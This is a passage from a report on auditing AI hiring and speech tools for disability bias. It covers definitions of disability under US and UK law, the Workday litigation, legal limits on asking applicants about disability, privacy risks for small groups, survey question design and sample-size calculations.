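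| Speech recognition: dysarthria | Slurred or slow speech, rare in training data | Errors on a recording of the person's speech | Communicating | Partial; may miss people whose usual listeners understand them |
| Speech recognition: stuttering | Repeated words and sounds | Errors on a recording, by type of stutter | Communicating | Poor |
| Speech recognition: deaf speakers | Unfamiliar pronunciation | Errors on a recording | Hearing | Poor; hearing and speech can differ |
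| Video interview or exam monitoring | Unexpected gaze or head position | Where the person looks, and why | Seeing | Partial; misses people watching an interpreter |
| Video interview | Restricted or unusual facial movement | Facial movement | None | None |
| Résumé screening | Gap in employment or mention of disability | Contents of the résumé | None | None |
| Image-only interface | No text or audio alternative | Ability to read the display | Seeing | Good, but may need a lower cut-off for small print |
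| Audio-only interview | No captions or text alternative | Ability to follow the audio | Hearing | Good, if the person's usual hearing aid works with the device |

### How a definition shapes what an audit can find

The match between question and system depends partly on what the auditor takes disability to be. Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues (2022), in *Definition drives design*, argue that the definition a designer starts from, often without noticing it, influences what an AI system is for, which data it uses and what it produces. They illustrate this by imagining software that reviews applications for disability benefits, designed in three ways:

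- Under the medical definition, it checks medical records against a list of impairments and may recommend further medical tests.
- Under the social definition, it looks for evidence of what the person has difficulty doing and what support would help, and may recommend an assessment of how they function.
- Under a relational definition, which treats disability as a matter of relationships and political power, it looks for gaps in the person's support and suggests other services.

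The first system could turn down a woman with severe arthritis but no qualifying diagnosis, and the second could accept her. If the auditor also defined disability by diagnosis, she would be in the nondisabled group, and the audit could find that the first system treats disabled people well. An auditor who uses the designer's definition may therefore miss the people the design leaves out.

These systems are imaginary, so they can't show how much the definition matters in practice compared with, for example, data quality. But whatever the size of the effect, the argument gives auditors a reason to find out which definition a system's designers used and to check the results with at least one other definition.

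Tang and colleagues go further and question whether people should be divided into "disabled" and "nondisabled". Their example is Martha's Vineyard, an American island known for a community where everyone used sign language, so people who couldn't sign seemed disabled. An audit still has to compare groups, but the auditor can accept this argument and define the groups by what the system requires users to do, such as speak aloud or look at a camera.

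### Choosing groups for each system

Evidence from healthcare suggests that developers rarely choose groups this way. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in medical AI. Of these, 90% compared demographic groups, mostly by sex, race or age, and 14% used clinical characteristics, such as having a particular disease.

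The researchers then interviewed 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three tools that Stanford's hospitals were considering. One predicted which laboratory tests were unnecessary, another screened for a rare heart condition, and the third predicted which patients would soon return to the hospital. The interviewers asked whether any patients or clinicians might be more likely to be harmed than others. From the answers, the researchers identified 11 groups that might be at risk: six for the laboratory tool, one for the heart tool and four for the readmission tool. Most were defined by clinical or socioeconomic characteristics, which a standard demographic comparison would not have covered.

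The interviews identified groups that people were worried about, not groups that the tools had harmed, and all three tools came from one institution. Still, the method costs little and would suit disability well. For a video-interview tool, an auditor could ask disabled people and disability organizations which applicants might look away from the camera. The answers might include blind applicants, deaf applicants with interpreters and autistic applicants who find eye contact uncomfortable. The same feature of the tool affects all of these applicants, but they would be spread across several WG-SS domains or missing from all of them.

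### The case for a common definition

If every auditor chooses different groups, nobody can compare the results. An employer deciding between two interview tools would learn little if one tool's audit covered blind applicants and the other's covered applicants who stutter. Research on race shows how much definitions can vary. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a review that found 14 different racial classifications in 60 papers on algorithmic fairness, none of which matched the categories of the US census. They also cite evidence that small changes in definition can double a measured disparity.

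If a company chooses the groups, it could also leave out the people its product serves worst. Choosing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor tested 11 groups independently, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 43%. Naming the groups in advance would stop the company from dropping groups after seeing their results, but the auditor would still have to adjust for the number of tests.

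A broad definition can also reveal failures that nobody foresaw. Wang and colleagues found 175 examples of harm in 76 publications, some affecting disabled people generally and others only people with certain disabilities. Interviews about a tool's likely effects would probably miss some of these harms. If an audit using the WG-SS found an unexplained gap for people who have difficulty concentrating, the auditor would know where to start looking.

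These are good reasons to ask both standard and specific questions, but a common definition doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In the study by Moure and colleagues, two-thirds of the recordings came from people with Parkinson's disease. If each of the four conditions had counted equally, the best system's error rate would have been 20.2% instead of 13.4%. The choice of speakers can also change which system looks better. The best system overall had a higher error rate than the second-best for people with Parkinson's disease, 7.3% against 6.8%, but a lower one for people with cerebral palsy, 33.3% against 36.5%. Two companies could both report results for "people with communication difficulties" and reach opposite conclusions about the same two systems. For a fair comparison, they would need to test the systems on the same recordings, or at least on the same mix of speakers.

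## Whom does discrimination law protect, and may an auditor ask about disability?

US disability law protects many people whom the WG-SS and the ACS-6 do not count as disabled, including some who have recovered and some who never had a disability. An auditor who used these standard survey questions would therefore identify too small a group. The same law limits what employers may ask job applicants about their health, so the employer may have no lawful way to ask applicants better questions.

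### What counts as a disability under the ADA

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) prohibits disability discrimination by, among others, employers with at least 15 employees. A current impairment counts as a disability if it substantially limits a major life activity, such as seeing, walking, concentrating or working. Survey questions match this part of the definition most closely, but the law has no fixed cut-off like "a lot of difficulty". Courts compare the person with most people in the general population, and under federal regulations the impairment need not prevent or severely restrict the activity. Some people who answer "some difficulty" on the WG-SS would therefore qualify.

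The law also protects people with a record of such an impairment. A woman who recovered from cancer five years ago may have no difficulty with anything today, but an employer still can't reject her because of her medical history.

Finally, the law protects people whom an employer regards as impaired. If a manager turns down an applicant because he mistakes a harmless tremor for Parkinson's disease, the applicant can sue. No questionnaire could count these people in advance, because their protection depends on what the employer believes. It is less clear how this part of the definition applies when software gives an applicant a lower score after inferring an illness from a résumé, and no one at the company forms a belief about the applicant's health.

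Congress widened the definition of disability in 2008, after Supreme Court rulings that it considered too narrow. The list of major life activities now includes major bodily functions, such as normal cell growth and brain and endocrine (hormone) function. A man who controls his diabetes with insulin may have no trouble with everyday tasks, but he has a disability under the law because the disease limits his endocrine function.

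Under the amendments, a condition that comes and goes also counts if it would be substantially limiting when active. The woman with multiple sclerosis in the earlier example is therefore disabled under the ADA in her good months too. Courts must also ignore the benefits of medication, hearing aids, prosthetic limbs and most other aids, but they do take ordinary glasses and contact lenses into account. The WG-SS also takes glasses into account but, unlike the ADA, does the same for hearing aids.

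| Applicant | Protected by the ADA? | Protected by the UK Equality Act? | Counted by the WG-SS at its recommended cut-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has multiple sclerosis and is having a good month | Yes | Yes, from diagnosis | Not if she answers about today |
| Would hear very little without his hearing aid, but hears well with it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sees well with ordinary glasses | No | No | No |
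| Recovered from cancer and has no difficulties | Yes, through her record | Yes, through her past disability | No |
| Has a harmless tremor that a manager takes for Parkinson's disease | Yes, if the manager rejects him for it | Yes, if the manager rejects him for it | No |
| Broke a leg last week | Usually not | Usually not | Yes, if she reports a lot of difficulty walking |

The UK's Equality Act 2010 defines disability as an impairment with a substantial and long-term adverse effect on normal day-to-day activities. "Substantial" means only "more than minor or trivial", and "long-term" usually means at least 12 months. The Act has no general rule about bodily functions, but cancer, HIV and multiple sclerosis count as disabilities from diagnosis. For most other conditions, a tribunal considers how the person would manage without treatment. The two countries' laws therefore classify most of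 the people in the table the same way, and both differ from the WG-SS.

### How many protected people the ACS-6 misses

*Federal Surveys Undercount People with Disabilities* (2026), a study by an economist at the Social Security Administration, estimates how much the ACS-6 undercounts people with disabilities as the amended ADA defines them. It uses three national surveys that asked people aged 18 to 64 the ACS-6 questions and also asked about cancer, diabetes, epilepsy or major depression. Federal regulations list all four as examples of conditions that limit a bodily function.

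| People aged 18 to 64 | Survey | Answered yes to any ACS-6 question |
|---|---|---|
| Ever had cancer or diabetes | Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, 2022 | 25% |
| Ever had cancer, diabetes or epilepsy | National Health Interview Survey, 2015 and 2017 | 34% |
| Ever had a major depressive episode | National Survey on Drug Use and Health, 2020 | 38% |
| Have difficulty working or doing manual tasks | Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, 2022 | 68% |
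| Have difficulty working or doing manual tasks | National Health Interview Survey, 2015 and 2017 | 69% |

These shares are far below the ones Landes and his co-authors found, such as 81% for diabetes, because their study included only people whose condition limited their activities. The Social Security study includes everyone who has ever had the condition, since the ADA protects people whose condition limits a bodily function, even if it doesn't limit their daily activities, and people with a record of disability. Including past conditions explains some of the shortfall. Among people who had a depressive episode in the past year, 49% answered yes to an ACS-6 question, compared with 38% of people who had ever had an episode.

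The study then estimates that the share of working-age Americans counted as disabled would rise from 11.1% to 27.1%, or by about 33 million people, if the ACS also identified people who had ever had any of the four conditions. No survey covered all four conditions, so the estimate relies on a statistical model, but simple arithmetic gives its likely limits. In the health interviews, 8.9% of people answered no to every ACS-6 question but had a history of cancer, diabetes or epilepsy. In the drug use survey, 10.5% answered no to every question but had experienced a depressive episode. If everyone in the smaller group also belonged to the larger one, the expansion would add 10.5 percentage points, for a total of 21.6%. If nobody belonged to both, it would add 19.4 points, for a total of 30.5%.

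The study describes the 27% figure as rough. It leaves the Census Bureau and others to decide whether the ACS-6 should follow the amended law. It does not measure whether the additional people face discrimination. It mentions that the WG-SS also leaves out bodily functions, but does not test how many of these people the WG-SS would find.

The figure is also not a count of everyone the ADA protects. It could be too high, because the study treats everyone who has had one of the conditions as legally disabled. The regulations make that a reasonable assumption for these four conditions, but courts decide case by case and might not count someone who had a small skin cancer removed decades ago. The figure could also be too low, because many other conditions qualify and surveys can't identify people whom employers wrongly regard as disabled.

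### The disability claims against Workday

A lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to process job applications, shows why people with a medical history could matter in an audit. Derek Mobley sued in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections from companies that used the software. He is a Black man over 40 who identifies as having anxiety and depression, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025). After two rounds of motions to dismiss, the court let him pursue claims that the screening tools had a disparate impact, meaning that they disadvantaged applicants by race, age and disability even if nobody intended it.

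Jill Hughes, a later plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday*, is a cancer survivor with asthma. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed her ADA claim because the complaint contained "no factual allegations" about how Workday's products disadvantaged people with physical disabilities (HR Dive, 2026). The plaintiffs had alleged that assessments and personality tests could reveal anxiety or depression, but in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing (2026) doubted that screening tools could detect cancer or asthma.

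The plaintiffs then alleged that the tools could pick up signs of illness such as interruptions in employment, medical leave, and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery. In June the judge let the amended claim go ahead. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that the judge rejected Workday's argument that the plaintiffs had no permission to add this theory. The judge did not find that the tools use such signs. Workday denies the claims and told HR Dive that its tools are not trained to use or even identify characteristics such as disability. This is a better defense against a claim of deliberate discrimination than against one of disparate impact, because a tool can penalize a gap in employment without identifying its cause.

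If Hughes's theory were right about some tool, an audit based on the ACS-6 could miss the effect entirely. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs through such a tool. The ACS-6 counts 110 of them as disabled, and another 160 have a medical history that the ADA covers. These are roughly the proportions in the Social Security study. Because many of the 160 have gaps in their résumés, the tool advances 35% of them and 60% of everyone else.

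| Who counts as disabled | Disabled applicants who advance | Other applicants who advance | Disabled group's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People counted by the ACS-6 | 66 of 110 (60%) | 494 of 890 (55.5%) | 1 |
| Those people and the 160 with a medical history | 122 of 270 (45.2%) | 438 of 730 (60%) | 0.75 |

The ACS-6 counts the people the tool harms as nondisabled, so disabled applicants appear to do better than others. The legal definition reveals the harm in this case but, like any wide definition, it could hide harm that affects only blind applicants.

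A good impact ratio also gives an employer limited legal protection. The ADA restricts selection criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, either "an individual with a disability" or a group of people with disabilities. One blind applicant could therefore challenge a gaze-tracking interview even if disabled applicants as a whole advanced at the same rate as everyone else. The employer would have to show that the criterion was job-related and necessary for the business.

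The court has not yet decided whether the claims against Workday can proceed as a class action. The plaintiffs requested class status on September 14, 2026, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), and a hearing is scheduled for March 9, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the proposed classes cover disability as well as race, sex and age, and that Workday opposed them in November. Workday argues that employers make the decisions and configure the tools differently.

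Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data Workday had handed over contained no ages. Employers collect disability status even less consistently than age, so a statistical case about disability is likely to face the same obstacle. There are enough applications to analyze. The plaintiffs say that people submitted more than 356 million through Workday's recruiting software in 2024.

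### What US employers may ask

The ADA is one reason these data are scarce. Before offering someone a job, an employer may not ask whether the person has a disability, or how severe it is. It may ask whether the applicant can do specific tasks the job requires. After making an offer, it may ask medical questions if it asks everyone entering the same type of job, and it must keep the answers confidential. But by then the screening tool has rejected most applicants an auditor would need to count.

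Rewording a question to avoid the word "disability", as the Washington Group advises, doesn't stop it from being disability-related. The EEOC treats any question as disability-related if it is likely to draw out information about a disability, as "Do you have difficulty hearing, even if using a hearing aid?" is.

The EEOC has long allowed employers to invite applicants to voluntarily identify themselves as disabled for affirmative action, meaning efforts to recruit and employ more disabled people. The employer must explain the purpose and keep the answers confidential. A bias audit might support such efforts, but it is unclear whether an employer may ask if it wants the data only for an audit.

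Until 2026, federal contractors had a clearer basis for asking about disability because the government required them to ask. According to Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework*, they had to invite all applicants to say whether they had a disability, and ask employees when they were hired and again every five years. The standard form, CC-305, let people decline to answer. It asked whether they had a disability or had ever had one, and listed examples such as cancer, diabetes, epilepsy and depression, which made it closer to the ADA's definition than the ACS-6 is.

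On August 21, 2026, the Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) published a rule, effective in late September, that retired the form and ended the requirement to ask about disability. Goldstein (2026), in *OFCCP Ends Disability Utilization Goals and Inquiries into Disability*, explains that the office relied on its view that the ADA bars employers "without exception" from asking applicants about disability.

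Lawyers and employer groups have reached slightly different conclusions. DirectEmployers (2026), an association of employers, told its members they could still voluntarily ask about disability if they complied with the ADA. But if the OFCCP is right about the ADA, no such question to applicants could comply. Proskauer's *OFCCP New Rule Eliminates Many Disability-Related Obligations* notes the office's warning that contractors who voluntarily keep collecting the data must make sure this is legal. An employer could reasonably decide that the risk outweighs the value of an audit, especially since New York City's audit law doesn't require results for disability.

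Contractors' existing records may still be useful for auditing past decisions, but will become less relevant as the tools change. None of these rules stops a researcher who is not acting for an employer from asking volunteers about disability in a user test.

### The UK and the European Union

British law is more permissive about monitoring. The Equality Act generally bars employers from asking about health before offering a job, but it allows questions asked to monitor the diversity of applicants, such as a disability question on a monitoring form. The employer must still comply with data protection law, which gives health information extra protection.

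The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats information about disability as health data, which organizations may process only under an exception such as explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis in hiring because applicants may not feel free to refuse, but it is easier to defend in a user test, where a volunteer loses nothing by saying no.

The EU's AI Act also allows companies that develop high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many hiring tools, to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. The companies must restrict access to the data, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to organizations that use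 them. This would matter for hiring because the employer, not the developer, usually deals with applicants. An employer would need to confirm that the wider permission is in force before relying on it.

The original permission also bars other parties from accessing the sensitive data, which could be awkward for an outside auditor. To solve this, the developer can do the calculations and the auditor can check how it did them, an approach Lam and colleagues call indirect verification. They prefer it partly because auditors who run the tests themselves may be less able to judge those tests impartially. However, it makes the auditor depend more on the developer's evidence.

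### Why answers depend on who is asking

Even where the law allows a question, people may not answer it on a job application as they would in a survey. The Social Security study reports different disability rates from four national surveys that asked people aged 18 to 64 the same six ACS questions. The share who counted as disabled was 11.1% in the ACS, 11.2% in the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, 14.4% in the National Health Interview Survey and 16.2% in the National Survey on Drug Use and Health. The Bureau of Labor Statistics suggests that a survey's context may explain some of the variation, and that people may report conditions more readily in a survey about health. But the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey is also about health, and its figure is almost the same as the ACS figure. The surveys also took place in different years, so context can't explain the whole range.

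More importantly, a job application differs from all four because the employer receives the answer while deciding whether to hire the person. The Census Bureau publishes only statistics and has no power over the respondent's career, but a job applicant has to trust the employer's promise that recruiters won't see the answer. Wheelchair users have less to lose by answering yes than people with hidden disabilities, because the interviewer will soon see their disability anyway, so the people who disclose are likely to differ from those who don't.

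Underreporting can also make an employer look worse than it is. Under the old rules, federal contractors had a goal that at least 7% of their workers be disabled, according to CalChamber's *OFCCP Publishes Final Rules Changing Federal Contractor Obligations*. If 11% of a company's workers were disabled but only half of them disclosed it, the company would record 5.5% and appear to miss the goal.

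People make similar judgments when they talk to AI assistants. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri and colleagues asked 12 disabled Americans whether they had told an assistant about their disability. Six first described an instruction they had given it rather than a diagnosis. One blind participant tells the assistant about using a screen reader and asks it to avoid unnecessary asterisks. Another participant asks for wheelchair-accessible outings but has never named the condition that requires the wheelchair. A participant with hearing loss had disclosed nothing, partly because typing to a chatbot already works well for people who can't hear.

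A company that searched its chat logs for diagnoses would miss many of these users. Searching for needs, such as screen readers or step-free access, would find more of them but still miss people who can use the product without making a special request. Such a search would also use information that people gave for another purpose.

Participants' openness with assistants seemed to depend on whom they thought they were telling. Six found it easier to tell an assistant than a person, because the assistant wouldn't judge them. One of the six said that rideshare drivers had canceled after learning that the participant was blind. Three others disclosed less to an assistant than to a person they trusted, because they were thinking of the company that stores the conversation. One participant who had been open with an assistant later wondered whether its developer had read those chats before rejecting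 an internship application. There is no evidence that it had, but the worry could make people less willing to answer an audit question.

Five participants would let a company reuse their information if it was not tied to their identity and served a shared purpose, such as research. One suggested keeping it for no more than a year. An auditor could offer similar terms. However, most of the 12 participants were experienced technology users, and the researchers recruited them through disability organizations and online groups, so the counts don't measure how common these views are.

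A larger survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, which Taheri and colleagues cite, also suggests that people's willingness to share sensitive information depends on who receives it. Sixty percent of respondents said they would prefer an AI tool to a human reader for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents said they would prefer the tool if the images went to a technology company. An auditor who promises confidentiality should therefore say exactly who will receive the answers, including whether the company under audit will.

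### Why small groups are easy to identify

Removing names may not be enough to keep that promise. Suppose a company publishes year-to-date totals for its hiring tool each month. In May, the totals show that 8 deaf people have applied and 5 have advanced. In June, they show 9 and 5. Anyone who knows that only one person with a hearing aid applied in June can work out that this person told the company they were deaf and that the tool rejected their application. Breaking the results down by sex, race and age would make this easier, because many groups would contain only one person.

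One precaution is to withhold results for small groups, but this could hide results for the people a tool treats worst. Another is to give the auditor only totals, not individual records. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) cites a 2021 investigation by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights into an algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud. Although the institute had only tables comparing the algorithm's decisions across groups, its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

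Zaccour and colleagues also tested adding random noise to such tables using differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one person's record can affect what a company publishes. A setting called ε (epsilon) controls the limit. Including or removing one person can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, or about 1.65 when ε is 0.5. Lower values give more privacy but require more noise. In their simulations of racial gaps, tables based on 1,000 people remained reliable with ε at about 0.5. With more than 5,000 people, ε could be as low as 0.05.

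Those results may not hold for small disability groups. With ε at 0.5, the noise added to each number in the table has a standard deviation of √2 / 0.5, or about 2.8 people. If 600 of 1,200 disabled applicants advance, an error of 3 people hardly changes the 50% selection rate. If 6 of 12 blind applicants advance, the published counts of those who advanced and those who did not could easily be 9 and 3, a rate of 75%, or 3 and 9, a rate of 25%.

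Small samples are a problem even without noise. In one of the simulations, an algorithm's predictions differed between Black and White people by 7 percentage points. More than 10% of random samples of 1,000 people showed the gap in the wrong direction, as did 25% of samples of 500. Black people made up 57% of that dataset, and comparisons are most precise when the two groups are about the same size. If selection rates vary to a similar extent, an audit in which 11% of applicants are disabled would need about 2,500 people to be as precise as one of those samples of 1,000. It would need about 15,000 for a group that makes up 1.7% of applicants, which is the share of Americans with a hearing disability at the recommended WG-SS cut-off.

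## How could an auditor define and count disabled users?

An auditor can ask every applicant or test user the same short set of questions, keep each answer, and decide in advance which answers count as a disability. Survey organizations have long experience with most of these steps. An audit also needs a few steps that surveys do not, such as recording how a person's speech sounds.

The next table gives a plan for two cases. "Established" marks steps that survey organizations already follow, and "inference" marks steps that seem to follow from survey research but still need testing in AI audits. The outcome audit assumes that the law allows the questions and that an outside research group holds the answers and gives the employer only totals.

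| Step | Outcome audit of a video-interview tool | User test of a voice assistant | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the groups and the main cut-off | Before anyone opens the hiring results | Before the first session | Established |
| Choose whom to ask | Everyone who applies in a set period | A national panel, plus volunteers from disability organizations | Established |
| Ask the disability questions | With the application, before any decision | When people volunteer | Questions established, timing inferred |
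| Measure the trait that matters for the system | Ask about looking at a camera and moving the face | Record 30 seconds of speech | Inference |
| Check how the person is that day | On the day of the interview | At the start of the session | Inference |
| Compare results | Share of each group that advances | Share of spoken requests the assistant carries out | Established |
| Compare the sample with the population | Applicants against local figures | Users against national figures | Established |
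| Show how missed people could change the result | A range that allows for people who decline to answer | A fuller interview with a random few whom the questions did not count | Inference |

### The questions

| Question | What it adds | Cost in time and privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does a condition, impairment or disability affect daily activities or require equipment? | People whose difficulties the six standard questions don't cover | A few seconds; the word "disability" may put some people off |
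| 2. The WG-SS or ACS-6, with every answer kept | Results by domain, comparison with published figures and, with the WG-SS, several cut-offs | About a minute; reveals particular difficulties |
| 3. Which types of disability apply? (choose all, with space to write) | Results by type, and conditions missing from the list | Perhaps 30 seconds, plus the work of sorting the text; may reveal a diagnosis |
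| 4. Does the difficulty stay the same or come and go? | Separates a mild, constant problem from a severe, occasional one | A few seconds; reveals little more |
| 5. Which aids do you use? | Equipment that the system has to work with | Perhaps 15 seconds; a rare device can identify its user |
| 6. A question or recording about the trait that matters | The people this system is most likely to fail | Up to 30 seconds; a recording can identify the speaker |

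The time for the standard questions comes from a Census Bureau test, and the other times are rough estimates. If the whole set takes three minutes, 5,400 people would spend a total of 270 hours answering it.

The 2019 National Survey on Health and Disability, run from the University of Kansas, used a broad question similar to the one in the table. The 2023–24 version asked about any health condition, mental health condition or disability lasting at least six months, whether or not it affected daily life. *Counting everyone*, by Hall and colleagues, reports on 1,916 people who said yes to that later version, to any ACS-6 question, or to both. The broad question identified 97.4% of them and the ACS-6 identified 88.8%. Among people whose main condition was mental illness, the broad question missed 1.7% and the ACS-6 missed 17.8%.

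The older version is probably better for an audit. The newer one would count people with hay fever or well-controlled high blood pressure, and an auditor can't estimate how many from the survey, because it recruited through disability and illness organizations. Neither version should replace the standard questions, since 49 people in the later survey answered no to the broad question but yes to at least one ACS-6 question.

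The effect of adding a direct question is clearer in a nationally representative sample. *A comparative analysis of self-identification and functional measures of disability* (Rennane and Morris, 2025) used a US online panel whose members had answered the WG-SS, the ACS-6 and a direct question about whether they considered themselves disabled. The WG-SS counted about 10% of adults, and including everyone who called themselves disabled raised this to 21%. With the ACS-6, the share rose from about 20% to 26%. Of the people the direct question added to the WG-SS group, 14% had reported no difficulty in any of the six domains, so no cut-off would have included them. But about a third of the people the WG-SS counted did not consider themselves disabled, so an auditor needs both kinds of question.

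Question order also matters. The 2019 Kansas survey asked the broad question first, but the Washington Group warns that mentioning disability first affects people's answers to its questions. Mont and colleagues also suggest putting any extra questions after the core set. An auditor who uses the WG-SS should therefore ask it before the broad question. With the ACS-6, the order in the table matches the survey that produced the 2019 miss rates. In either case, everyone should answer both the broad question and the question set, so that a single "no" doesn't exclude anyone.

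A list that lets participants select every disability type that applies suits an audit better than the Kansas survey's single main category, since many people have more than one disability. Hall and colleagues suggest that algorithms could sort most written answers, but with a few hundred disabled participants, two people could sort the answers by hand and then delete the original text.

An auditor needs a separate question to find out whether a difficulty comes and goes. Telling people to average their good and bad days before answering may not work, because the Washington Group (2020) found that respondents often forget or ignore long instructions of this kind.

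The question about aids fills a gap in the WG-SS but creates a privacy risk. *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019) points out that the only wheelchair user in a neighborhood is easy to identify even in data without names. The auditor should list only aids that could affect the system. For a voice assistant, the list would include a speech-generating device but not an artificial leg.

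The last question depends on how the system fails. For the interview tool, it could be "Does anything make it hard for you to look at a camera or move your face during a video call?" This would group applicants whom the standard questions would separate or miss. Nobody has tested this wording, so the auditor should first try it on about a dozen people and ask how they understood it.

### Reporting the results

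An auditor should fix the cut-offs before seeing any results, as Steinweg and colleagues did with the criteria for the Census Bureau's test. Otherwise, the company could choose the cut-offs that make its product look best.

Suppose 5,700 people apply through the video-interview tool, and 5,400 of them answer the questions. The auditor has named "a lot of difficulty" as the main cut-off and promised to publish three other results. Each interval in the table gives a range of true ratios that fit the data at the 95% level.

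| Who counts as disabled | Disabled applicants who advance | Other applicants who advance | Impact ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WG-SS, "a lot of difficulty" or more | 135 of 437 (30.9%) | 39.9% | 0.77 (0.67–0.90) |
| That group, plus everyone who says yes to the broad question | 385 of 1,100 (35.0%) | 40.2% | 0.87 (0.80–0.95) |
| WG-SS, "some difficulty" or more | 620 of 1,712 (36.2%) | 40.5% | 0.89 (0.83–0.96) |
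| People who find it hard to look at a camera or move their face | 18 of 90 (20.0%) | 39.5% | 0.51 (0.33–0.77) |

The main result is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, but its interval extends well above 0.8. The two wider groups meet the threshold. The smallest group provides the clearest evidence of harm because its whole interval is below 0.8. These 90 people make up 1.7% of the applicants who answered, so an auditor could leave them out under a rule like New York City's.

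The other 300 applicants declined to answer, and 84 of them advanced. The main ratio would be 0.75 if all 300 were disabled and 0.79 if none were. But the full range is much wider, from 0.51 if the disabled people among them were exactly those the tool rejected to 1.10 if they were exactly those who advanced. The auditor should publish the full range, along with a similar one for disabled people whose answers didn't identify them as disabled.

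The auditor should also report who answered. *The Prevalence and Correlates of Disability in Singapore* describes a national survey that left out anyone who needed another person to answer for them. This rule excluded people with communication difficulties, and the researchers dropped the WG-SS question about communicating. A voice-assistant test with the same rule would miss some of the people most likely to have trouble with the product. The auditor should let participants have a helper and record when they use one.

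An auditor can check whether disabled people are missing from the sample by comparing it with population figures. The ACS-6 is the most practical US benchmark, but the sample and the benchmark have to cover similar people. Under the ACS-6, 13.9% of people in the bureau's test, which included children, counted as disabled. Among adults in the panel used by Rennane and Morris, the figure was about 20%. For a definition closer to US disability law, the auditor could use the rough estimate in *Federal Surveys Undercount People with Disabilities*.

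Suppose 4% of a voice assistant's users aged 25 to 39 count as disabled on the ACS-6, compared with 8.3% of the population that age. Disabled people may have given up on the product, hidden their disabilities, or been unable to use the survey form. The auditor would have to investigate to find out which.

### How many people does an audit need?

The number depends mainly on the size of the difference the auditor wants to detect. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is

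*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *n* is the number of people in each group, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To detect the difference between rates of 40% and 31%, the auditor needs about 440 people in each group.

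Finding 440 disabled people requires screening many more people, as the middle column of the next table shows. An outcome audit needs fewer disabled people because it already has a result for every applicant. The nondisabled group is large, so its rate is very precise, and 210 to 245 disabled applicants are enough.

| Share the questions count as disabled | People to screen for a test with 440 in each group | Applicants needed for an outcome audit that uses everyone |
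|---|---|---|
| 13.9% (ACS-6) | 3,200 | 1,800 |
| 8.1% (WG-SS version in the Census Bureau's test) | 5,400 | 2,800 |
| 1% (a single, uncommon type) | 44,000 | 21,000 |

These figures assume that the questions classify everyone correctly. In the earlier hiring example, misclassification shrank a gap of 9 percentage points to 7. Detecting the smaller gap would take about 730 people in each group. Testing several groups also raises the number needed. If the auditor tests five groups and limits the risk of a false alarm to 1% for each, the number rises from 440 to about 650 people in each group.

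Detecting a difference also takes fewer people than showing that a tool fails the four-fifths threshold. With 440 people in each group and observed rates of 40% and 31%, the interval for the impact ratio would run from 0.65 to 0.93. The true ratio of 0.775 is so close to 0.8 that an auditor would need far more people than the table shows to get a firm answer about the threshold.

User tests can be much smaller when a system fails badly. If a voice assistant carries out 90% of requests for most people but only 60% for people with slurred speech, and each person makes one request, about 30 people per group would be enough to detect the gap. Having each person make more requests helps less than it may seem. Twenty requests from each of 30 people make 600 results, but someone whose first request fails is likely to have trouble with the rest. If the correlation between one person's results is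 0.5, the 600 results provide only about as much information as single requests from 57 people.

### Finding enough disabled people

Survey organizations often oversample small groups, meaning that they include more people from those groups than a random sample would. An auditor could screen a panel of 5,400 people for a user test, then invite all 437 who report "a lot of difficulty" or more and a random 440 of the other 4,963.

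This works well at the main cut-off but not at a lower one. About 113 of the 440 would report "some difficulty", so the wider disabled group would have about 550 people. Four-fifths of them would have a lot of difficulty, compared with a quarter of the same group in the full panel. If the auditor averaged their results, the wider group's results would look much like the narrow group's. The auditor could fix this by counting each of the 113 about 11 times, since each represents about 11 people in the panel, or by inviting a larger separate sample of people with some difficulty.

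The auditor will have to screen extra people because some of those invited to the user test won't come. If only a third came, as in the Census Bureau's repeat interviews, the auditor would have to screen about 16,000 people to get 440 disabled participants. The National Disability Rights Network notes that the bureau has long considered disabled people hard to count. The Kansas survey made it easier to take part by using a form that worked with screen readers and letting people answer by telephone or through someone else.

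Disability organizations can reach people whom a general panel rarely includes, but their members are not typical. In the later Kansas survey, which recruited through more than 80 organizations, conferences and meetings, 90.5% of participants identified as having a disability, compared with about 60% of the people counted as disabled by the ACS-6 in the national sample. Members may also know more about assistive technology than other disabled people, and so get better results from an AI system or notice more of its faults.

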